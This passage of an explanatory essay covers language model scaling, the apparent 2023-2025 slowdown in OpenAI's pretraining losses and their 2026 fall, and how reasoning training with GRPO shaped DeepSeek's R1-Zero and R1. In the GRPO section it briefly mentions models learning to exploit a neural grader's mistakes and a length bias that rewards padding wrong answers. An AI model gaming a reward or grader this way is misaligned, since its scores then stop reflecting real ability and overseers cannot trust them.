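*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-bench's 450 contributors, recounts that scores on knowledge tasks improved gradually with size, while scores on multi-step tasks often jumped at a particular scale. Such jumps are a reason to be careful about concluding that scale does not improve performance on a task. Rae and colleagues had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters and none above 280 billion, so they could not have distinguished a task that scale would never solve from one that needed a somewhat better model.

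*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. On a large share of the tasks in some categories, such as multi-step problems and computer code, no model, including PaLM, beat random guessing.

Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 difficult tasks of this sort in a set called BIG-Bench Hard, keeping only tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). The task list in *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) includes temporal sequences and navigate, a task about following directions on which all of the Gopher models had scored about 50%. When PaLM answered immediately, it did not beat the average rater on any of the 23 tasks. With chain-of-thought prompting, it did so on 10, and Codex, an OpenAI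 model trained on program code, did so on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). The lack of written steps had held PaLM back on those 10 tasks, but adding steps was not enough on the other 13.

Later gains in mathematics are much larger, but they are harder to interpret because developers had changed pretraining, later training and the length of answers. In 2021, Gopher did about as well as guessing on high-school questions, whereas GPT-5 mini scored 78% on the much harder OTIS Mock AIME.

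## Whether gains from pretraining slowed, and what changed in 2026

The belief that pretraining had stalled comes in large part from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and had no reasoning training. This made it an unusually direct public test of scale, and many people found the result disappointing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models. Apart from GPT-4.5's, the losses barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell steeply in 2026.

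So the sceptics were right that something slowed between 2023 and 2025, at least at OpenAI. It is less clear why it slowed, and whether the later fall came mainly from larger training runs or from better methods.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

The tenfold figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had a few days of early access. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes his notes and calls the improvements limited for that much extra compute. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives the same number more tentatively, based on OpenAI's remark that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities.

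OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o, the company's usual chat model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model on its high-effort setting:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
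| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its odds of a correct answer were 5.7 times as high on AIME and about twice as high on GPQA, which are large gains for a model without reasoning training. But o3-mini, which cost far less, was much better at hard mathematics, scoring 87.3% on AIME. GPT-4.5 had its biggest lead over o3-mini on SimpleQA, which mostly tests factual recall.

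The table doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also scaled up GPT-4.5's post-training and used training data derived from smaller models. The tenfold figure is also relative to GPT-4, not GPT-4o.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that the model's capabilities already lagged competitors. OpenAI's own testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query, a modest lead for such an expensive model. It was also slow, and OpenAI said on the day of release that it might stop offering the model to developers. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* described the model as a sign that scaling would continue, but also as one of the releases that made clear that pretraining alone would not bring the same level of breakthroughs.

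The muted reception is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. Karpathy recalled a hackathon where people tried to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly outperformed GPT-3.5. Convincing examples existed but were hard to find, even though few people now doubt GPT-4 was a big improvement. In 2025 users could also compare a new model with reasoning models, which had not existed when GPT-4 came out.

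### Falling returns or less scaling

When people say that pretraining slowed, some mean that extra compute improved models less than it used to, and others mean that companies stopped adding compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, each additional unit of compute always lowers loss by less than the one before. Returns would have fallen in a more worrying sense only if a large training run ended with a higher loss than the law predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team did not describe such a result. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the team, one member said that test loss "scales predictably and magically". Also according to the notes, OpenAI's version numbers go up by one for each hundredfold increase in compute and by half for each tenfold increase.

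The evidence that companies shifted spending from pretraining to post-training is better. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining.

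Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a company cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten without losing performance. In the example, spending $22 million would achieve the same performance as spending $202 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a factor of three would have been a strong reason to prioritize reasoning training.

This is how Epoch AI explains GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could instead have given GPT-4.5 a lot of reasoning training, but Epoch AI thinks the necessary experiments on such a large model would have taken too much time and compute. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

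This kind of post-training could not stay so cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. Tripling it would then cost an extra $400 million, the same as tripling the pretraining. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

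Other companies had also been slow to increase training compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the very largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would be a factor of 56 over that period. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same week as GPT-4.5, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger.

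However, the largest models were not always the best. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the leading models from other companies. This could be evidence of falling returns, but Meta may also have used a worse training recipe, and the rival models benefited from reasoning training.

A shortage of good text could also have slowed the gains. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula attributes about 0.034 of the loss to limited size and 0.084 to limited data. Ten times more compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would lower the loss by 0.034. If there were no more text and all the extra compute had to go into parameters, the loss would fall by only 0.018, about half as much, even though the formula would be the same. OpenAI says it scaled up both compute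 and data for GPT-4.5, so a shortage had not yet stopped it from adding data, though it may already have been using worse text.

Hardware and bad luck may also have played a part. Large new data centres such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were opening in phases, which limited how far a company could scale in 2024 and early 2025. Late in 2025, there were rumours that OpenAI had tried and failed to pretrain a new model. These problems are hard to separate from the change in priorities, because a company has less reason to retry a failed large run when reasoning training is delivering quick gains.

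### OpenAI's record

The figures that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 cover base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, gives four of the losses. The last two columns follow from them:

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
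| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The perplexities are low because much of a computer program is easy to predict. The differences between models are small per token, but they compound over a longer passage. For a typical 20-token line of code, GPT-4 assigns the correct line about 4 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, and GPT-6.2 Astra assigns it about 21 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

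The size of this improvement also depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text, which nobody knows. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed a quarter of the avoidable loss if that floor were 0.3, and about half if it were 0.6. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) attributes to Pachocki the related point that small reductions near the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence.

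Almost all of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026 or later. Mowshowitz observes in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later.

GPT-4.5 is an exception to this flat stretch. It was the only much larger base model OpenAI released in those years, and its loss fell to a level that the company's other models took about another year to reach, similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. This is good evidence that pretraining still worked in early 2025 and that OpenAI's later releases had gone back to cheaper base models, though it doesn't show that the improvement was worth the price.

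Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, with a break in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

The exact ratio is less reliable than the change of direction. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by 0.073. The first line therefore averages one large early improvement with a long period of very little improvement, rather than describing steady slow progress. The second line covers less than a year and only a few models, so delaying one release by a few months could noticeably change its slope.

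### How far the record can be trusted

During the period, OpenAI moved from a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to one with about 200,000, used in GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two models of equal capacity can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size.

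A change of tokenizer could hide a model's improvement on a chart of average loss per token. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the old model has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. The new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens. A new model that compresses the file 5% better has a total loss of 855, but its average is still 855 / 950 = 0.90. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would show the improvement.

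If OpenAI made no such correction, there may have been more progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the chart shows. But the tokenizer change happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall in 2026. For a tokenizer to cause that fall, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to one that cuts the test text into shorter pieces.

The test text is a more serious limitation, because it consists only of OpenAI's internal code. However, the company did not choose it to make the 2026 models look good. The GPT-4.5 team had already said in the interview that the internal codebase was its best held-out test, because the code was not on the internet and so could not have got into the training data.

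Still, a company that wants to sell programming tools has good reasons to put more code into pretraining, which would lower the loss on code more than the loss on novels or medical papers. Newer training data would also cover newer programming libraries, which helps if the test code uses them. Earlier OpenAI models may even have written some of the test code, which their successors might predict unusually well.

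Ivanov measured how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when the perplexity of their base models stays fixed. He got similar results whether he calculated perplexity on code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data, so code can stand in for other text reasonably well in those models. OpenAI's models could be different, especially if the company changed its data mix in 2026.

OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, which fits Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. But a small test set affects the level of the curve more than its shape, because every model predicts the same text and an easy sample would be easy for all of them. To produce an artifact in the shape, something would have to favour only the models from 2026, such as a change in the training data.

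Broader measures of ability don't show the same break, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes a note in which METR researcher Megan Kinniment and colleagues try to explain why OpenAI's losses depart from their trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A benchmark score depends partly on how a model uses the thousands of tokens it generates, which loss doesn't measure.

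Models may have become much better at using long answers in 2024 and 2025 while the loss stayed flat, and in 2026 the loss may have improved quickly while the use of long answers improved more slowly. An index that reflects both could then rise at an even pace throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual research. The indexes would also show no break if Ord were right, so the lack of one doesn't settle the matter. But the tokenizer and the small test set are poor explanations for the 2026 fall in loss, and better prediction of at least this kind of code seems much more likely.

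### What it would take to produce the 2026 fall

The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of how much more compute OpenAI would have needed. If the recipe had stayed the same, going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have required compute to grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.913}{0.761}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 1.2^{20} \approx 38.$$

That would be about four times the compute of GPT-4.5. The exponent comes from older models and different text, so only the estimate's order of magnitude is informative. The chart of loss against training compute that Raschka wants would replace this guess with a measurement.

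Better recipes reduce the compute required. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, the gains from data (12.0 times) and from models (3.7 times) were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that pace, the gains would total a factor of about 10 over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI would have needed only about four times GPT-4's compute.

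GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt this lower figure. It had ten times GPT-4's compute, and two years of better training methods should have been equivalent to a further 3.6-fold increase or so. By the same arithmetic, its loss should have been close to 0.76, but 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, reports that OpenAI's losses fell below 0.8 only with GPT-6. Either the gains that Patel and Han found in small models do not fully carry over to very large ones, or OpenAI did not manage to use them all in GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss could therefore plausibly have taken anywhere from 4 to 38 times GPT-4's compute to reach.

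Even the higher number is not extraordinary. If OpenAI had increased its pretraining compute fivefold every year since GPT-4, matching the growth of the industry's largest runs, it would have had about 280 times GPT-4's compute by the autumn of 2026. It is more unusual that so much of the improvement came within one year.

This supports gw's account that OpenAI spent 2026 applying two years of accumulated research and catching up with its own hardware. gw argues that the jump coincides with publicly known events and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis. gw dates the start of the recovery to the Spud model, but Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.3 was already better suggests that it began slightly earlier. Overlapping training runs could easily account for this small discrepancy.

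The flat years also need an explanation, because research did not stop in 2023. OpenAI may have used many of its better recipes to make models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction. If a new recipe is twice as efficient, a company can train a smaller model to the same loss and save money on every answer. Epoch AI mentions lower running costs as one possible reason OpenAI did not scale up pretraining for GPT-5. A chart of loss by release date would stay flat during this time, even though the recipes were improving.

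Another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributes OpenAI's 2026 progress mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing only a minor role so far. 苏 says the latest models have already contributed substantially to the design of new ones.

The two explanations imply different rates of decline in the loss in 2027. If gw is right, the decline should soon slow as the backlog runs out, unless OpenAI keeps making its training runs much bigger. If automation is becoming important, the decline should stay steep or get steeper. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, about two months of progress at METR's 2026 rate, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

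### Lower loss without much more compute

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses alongside OpenAI's. Both curves fall over time, so both companies are still improving at next-token prediction. The losses can't be used to tell which company has the better base models.

According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at around $2 \times 10^{25}$, which would put GPT-4.5 at about $2 \times 10^{26}$. If so, most of these Claude models took less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025 that they easily outperform. Much of this lead must come from reasoning training and other work after pretraining. If their loss also fell, Anthropic achieved that mainly with better data and methods.

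McCandlish's figure leaves out some of the compute that goes into a model. Epoch AI points out that the compute for a final training run excludes all the experiments before it, and that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The smaller model then seems to have needed little compute, although part of its quality comes from the compute that went into the larger one. The few Claude models above $10^{26}$ may also account for some of the lowest points on Anthropic's curve.

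Patel and Han's experiments suggest where such efficiency comes from. The oldest model recipe they tested was GPT-2's, and the newest was OLMo-2's, an open model with a better optimiser and better ways of keeping training stable. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections covered far more of the web, and some of their makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

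The separate effects of data and model recipe, added together, explained 88% of the variation in test scores. So a better text collection helped about equally with each recipe.

Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to make huge training runs possible, so they don't conclude that it mattered less than work on data. As models grow, the calculations can become unstable and the hardware can run out of memory. Many of the important inventions dealt with problems like these, and an experiment limited to small models shows almost none of their benefit.

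The same limitation could exaggerate the value of careful data selection. A small model has limited capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can learn from lower-quality text too, and a developer who filters too strictly has to train it on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. Companies train their leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so strict filtering hurts results even more.

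If data has driven most of the gains, progress could stall once companies have used up the good text on the internet, unless text written by models can replace it. Patel and Han did not test this and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by training models on different text and keeping whatever works best.

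Google's account of its own models suggests that pretraining gains did not slow equally at every company. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He rejected the idea that scaling was over and said that the step from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He gave no loss figures to support this, and companies tend to praise their own new products. But if he was right, Google's pretraining was improving quickly a few months before OpenAI's losses began to fall again.

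## What reasoning training did in o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, while its pretraining losses were barely improving. The model scored 74.4% on AIME, where GPT-4o had scored 9.3%. Better prediction of text is an unlikely cause of the jump, since GPT-4o has about the same loss as o3, the model that followed o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives these scores for a single attempt at each problem, with o1 on its longest thinking setting:

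| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The odds of a correct answer rose about 28-fold on AIME and 9-fold in physics, but only 1.4-fold in biology. Biology questions probably depend more on knowing facts and less on long calculations, and thinking longer doesn't help much if the model never learned the relevant fact.

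OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME score, one showing that it rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other that it rises with the compute the trained model uses to think before answering. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

OpenAI did not say how much compute o1's reasoning training took. It later showed a similar training chart for o3, and Epoch AI concluded that the compute axis most likely counts only reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on that chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if the axis counted all training. Epoch AI also reads the chart as showing that o3 had ten times as much reasoning training as o1. These charts suggest that a company can keep raising scores for a long time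 through reasoning training. However, a model also tends to write more as this training goes on, so the charts can't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer output.

### How the training works

OpenAI revealed little about its method, so most public knowledge of reasoning training comes from DeepSeek. The company described its own method in January 2025, in a paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, and *Nature* published a longer version that September. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and it repeats four steps:

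1. The current model writes several answers to the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 answers per problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
2. A program checks each final answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. The result is the answer's advantage.
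4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

For an answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a weak model makes four attempts at the bakery problem from the first section, where the correct answer is 269. The attempts below are invented, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

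| Model's answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 269 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 547 (added the 139 rolls) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 408 (forgot the 139 rolls) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 259 (slipped in the subtraction) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, using the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

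Dividing 0.75 by 0.433 gives an advantage of 1.73. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have received only 0.58, and the wrong one would have received −1.73.

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a pointless remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. This misplaced credit averages out over many answers. If the model is right more often when it checks its subtraction, checks will appear more often in rewarded answers, and the model will gradually check more without being instructed to.

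Two mechanisms keep the updates from going too far. The formula stops rewarding further increases in an answer's probability once it has risen by a set amount, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the newest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a full run.

Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to grade mathematics and programming, because a model can learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes. The method therefore suits mathematics problems with integer answers, which a program can check, better than short story writing, which has no comparable test of quality.

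The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since all the advantages are then zero. Training therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer about 56% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether training can also produce abilities that the base model lacked.

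Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 48% of what they would with eight correct. Without the division, they would sum to 23%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the same trade-off. The extra weight may be useful on very hard problems, where a correct answer is rare and informative, but it also goes to easy problems the model has nearly mastered.

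### R1-Zero, a model without worked examples

Developers had usually started post-training by training a model to imitate good answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model V3-Base. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, in separate marked sections, and gave an additional reward for following that format. The model had to learn what to write in the reasoning section by trial and error.

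Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper gave an end score of 71.0%.) When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem instead of a single answer, the score reached 86.7%.

Most of the improvement was on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version, breaks down R1-Zero's results on MATH by difficulty level. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90% over the whole training run.

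The answers also grew steadily longer, to thousands of tokens. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Guo and colleagues attribute the jumps to the new limit. This is fairly good evidence that the extra length helped, though some of the gain may have come from answers that the old limit would have cut off.

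But a model can also learn to write longer answers for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. Liu and colleagues point to a bias in the usual form of GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.001 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. The bias therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct.

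An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) fits this explanation. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct answers. When Liu and colleagues removed both the division by length and the division by standard deviation from the formula, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include the division by length, so it is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. Still, an increase in length is weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises, as it did in R1-Zero.

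*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated DeepSeek's approach with two base models, one of a trillion parameters and one of 104 billion. The larger model learned more from the same number of samples and reached higher final performance. This offers some support for the view that pretraining and reasoning training reinforce each other, though the two base models may differ in more than size.

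Tang and colleagues at first encouraged long answers by giving more weight to longer correct ones. The answers became so repetitive and circular that training grew unstable. The researchers then picked the shortest correct answer to each problem, had the model cut anything redundant, and retrained the base model on the results. They continued training with a formula that did not reward length. So at least some of the length that reinforcement learning produces is unnecessary, and developers can remove it without losing reasoning ability.

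### R1 compared with V3

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use, because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and often ignored formatting instructions. DeepSeek made R1 to fix these problems, training it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded keeping to one language.

The next stage was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), this stage restarted from V3-Base and used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning problems and general helpfulness. R1 therefore got much of its ability by imitating answers that earlier models had learned to produce through reinforcement learning.

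V3, R1-Zero and R1 all come from the same base model:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (a sample from MATH) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
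| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

In mathematics, R1-Zero nearly matched R1 without any worked examples, and it scored higher than R1 on GPQA. The later training stages mattered much more for programming and following instructions, where R1-Zero sometimes scored far below V3.

R1's lead in mathematics doesn't seem to come from memorised test questions. DeepSeek also tested V3 and R1 on a 2025 AIME paper, which appeared after R1's training. V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 (22%), and R1 averaged 11.3 (75%). R1 scored only slightly lower than on the 2024 contest, while V3 scored much lower, so R1's lead grew from 41 percentage points to 53. With so few questions, the increase could be partly chance, but R1 was clearly much better on new problems too.

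The gains extended beyond mathematics and science. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 beat V3 by 12 points in law, compared with 16 in engineering and 9 in mathematics. The smallest gain was in biology, at under 3 points. The improvement in the humanities and social sciences surprised DeepSeek's researchers, who suggest that a long chain of thought may help the model understand the question.

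V3 and R1 differ in output length as well as training. V3 could use at most 8,192 tokens per answer in the V3 report, while R1 could use 32,768. The next section discusses how to divide the credit between training and tokens.

### Why V3 is not a clean baseline

V3 learned partly from a reasoning model, although it came out a month before R1 and Epoch AI lists it as a non-reasoning model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to help produce the mathematics, programming and logic examples for V3's supervised training. Epoch AI reports that this version used an older base model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

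DeepSeek wanted the accuracy of the internal model without its long, badly formatted answers. It therefore trained specialist models on a mixture of ordinary solutions and R1's solutions, and then kept the specialists' best concise answers as examples for V3. The company tested how much this kind of data helps by adding it to V2.5's training:

| V2.5's training data | MATH-500 | Average length | LiveCodeBench | Average length |
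|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions only | 74.6% | 769 tokens | 31.1% | 718 tokens |
| Examples distilled from R1 | 83.2% | 1,510 tokens | 37.4% | 783 tokens |

Training on the distilled examples removed about a third of V2.5's errors on MATH-500. V3 also went through reinforcement learning, with GRPO and automatic checks on some mathematics and programming problems. V3 is therefore only partly a "non-reasoning model". It doesn't write very long chains of thought, but it has had some of the training that teaches other models to do so.

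R1's lead over V3, including the gap of 6.6 ECI points, therefore understates the effect of reasoning training, even though the two models share a base.

V3-Base is also an unfair baseline, but it overstates the effect of reasoning training, while V3 understates it. V3-Base scores only 15.6% on AIME 2024, partly because a raw base model often doesn't try to answer. When Liu and colleagues tested six base models without a template, V3-Base was the least likely to respond to a question with an answer. Ordinary chat training would fix much of this without any reasoning training. R1 scores 41 points higher than V3 on AIME 2024 and 64 points higher than V3-Base, so the effect of reasoning training on this base model is probably between the two.

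Even the base model's training data included text from other companies' post-trained models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add model-written text to V3-Base's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, before o1 came out, so these answers would mostly have had short steps, but they could still have taught V3-Base to lay out a solution. When pretraining data includes chatbot answers, it is hard to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns afterwards.

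### The gain in terms of pretraining compute

A rise from 9% to 74% on one test is hard to compare with a rise from 51% to 77% on another. In August 2025 Epoch AI converted such improvements into compute-equivalent gains, by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect the benchmark scores and training compute of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
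2. Fit an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts a model's score from its compute.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Divide by the compute of the corresponding non-reasoning model.

As a formula,

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{\text{compute of the non-reasoning model}}.$$

The result was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on OTIS Mock AIME and the hardest MATH problems, and with several versions of o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

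On these benchmarks, that is plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It also took little extra compute. Epoch AI assumes that the reasoning models in its comparison took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. DeepSeek reports a smaller share, with R1-Zero, R1 and the supervised data for R1 taking 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to train V3. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 20% of V3's pretraining cost. DeepSeek's total doesn't include the experiments that led up to these runs, but even several times as much would be small compared with a tenfold increase in pretraining.

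The estimated gain depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, especially near the top. Suppose the curve puts GPT-4o at 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.5. A reasoning model that scored 77% would have a gain of about 9. At 90% the gain would be 57, and at 95% it would be 224. Since five more percentage points can quadruple the estimate, a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could change it a great deal. Very large gains are also hypothetical, because there may not be enough text for the equivalent pretraining run.

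Epoch AI has too few models to fit the curve well, and it isn't sure which baseline to compare each reasoning model with. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 in more than reasoning training. Epoch AI made no estimate for DeepSeek because it had too few scores and V3 is a very impure baseline.

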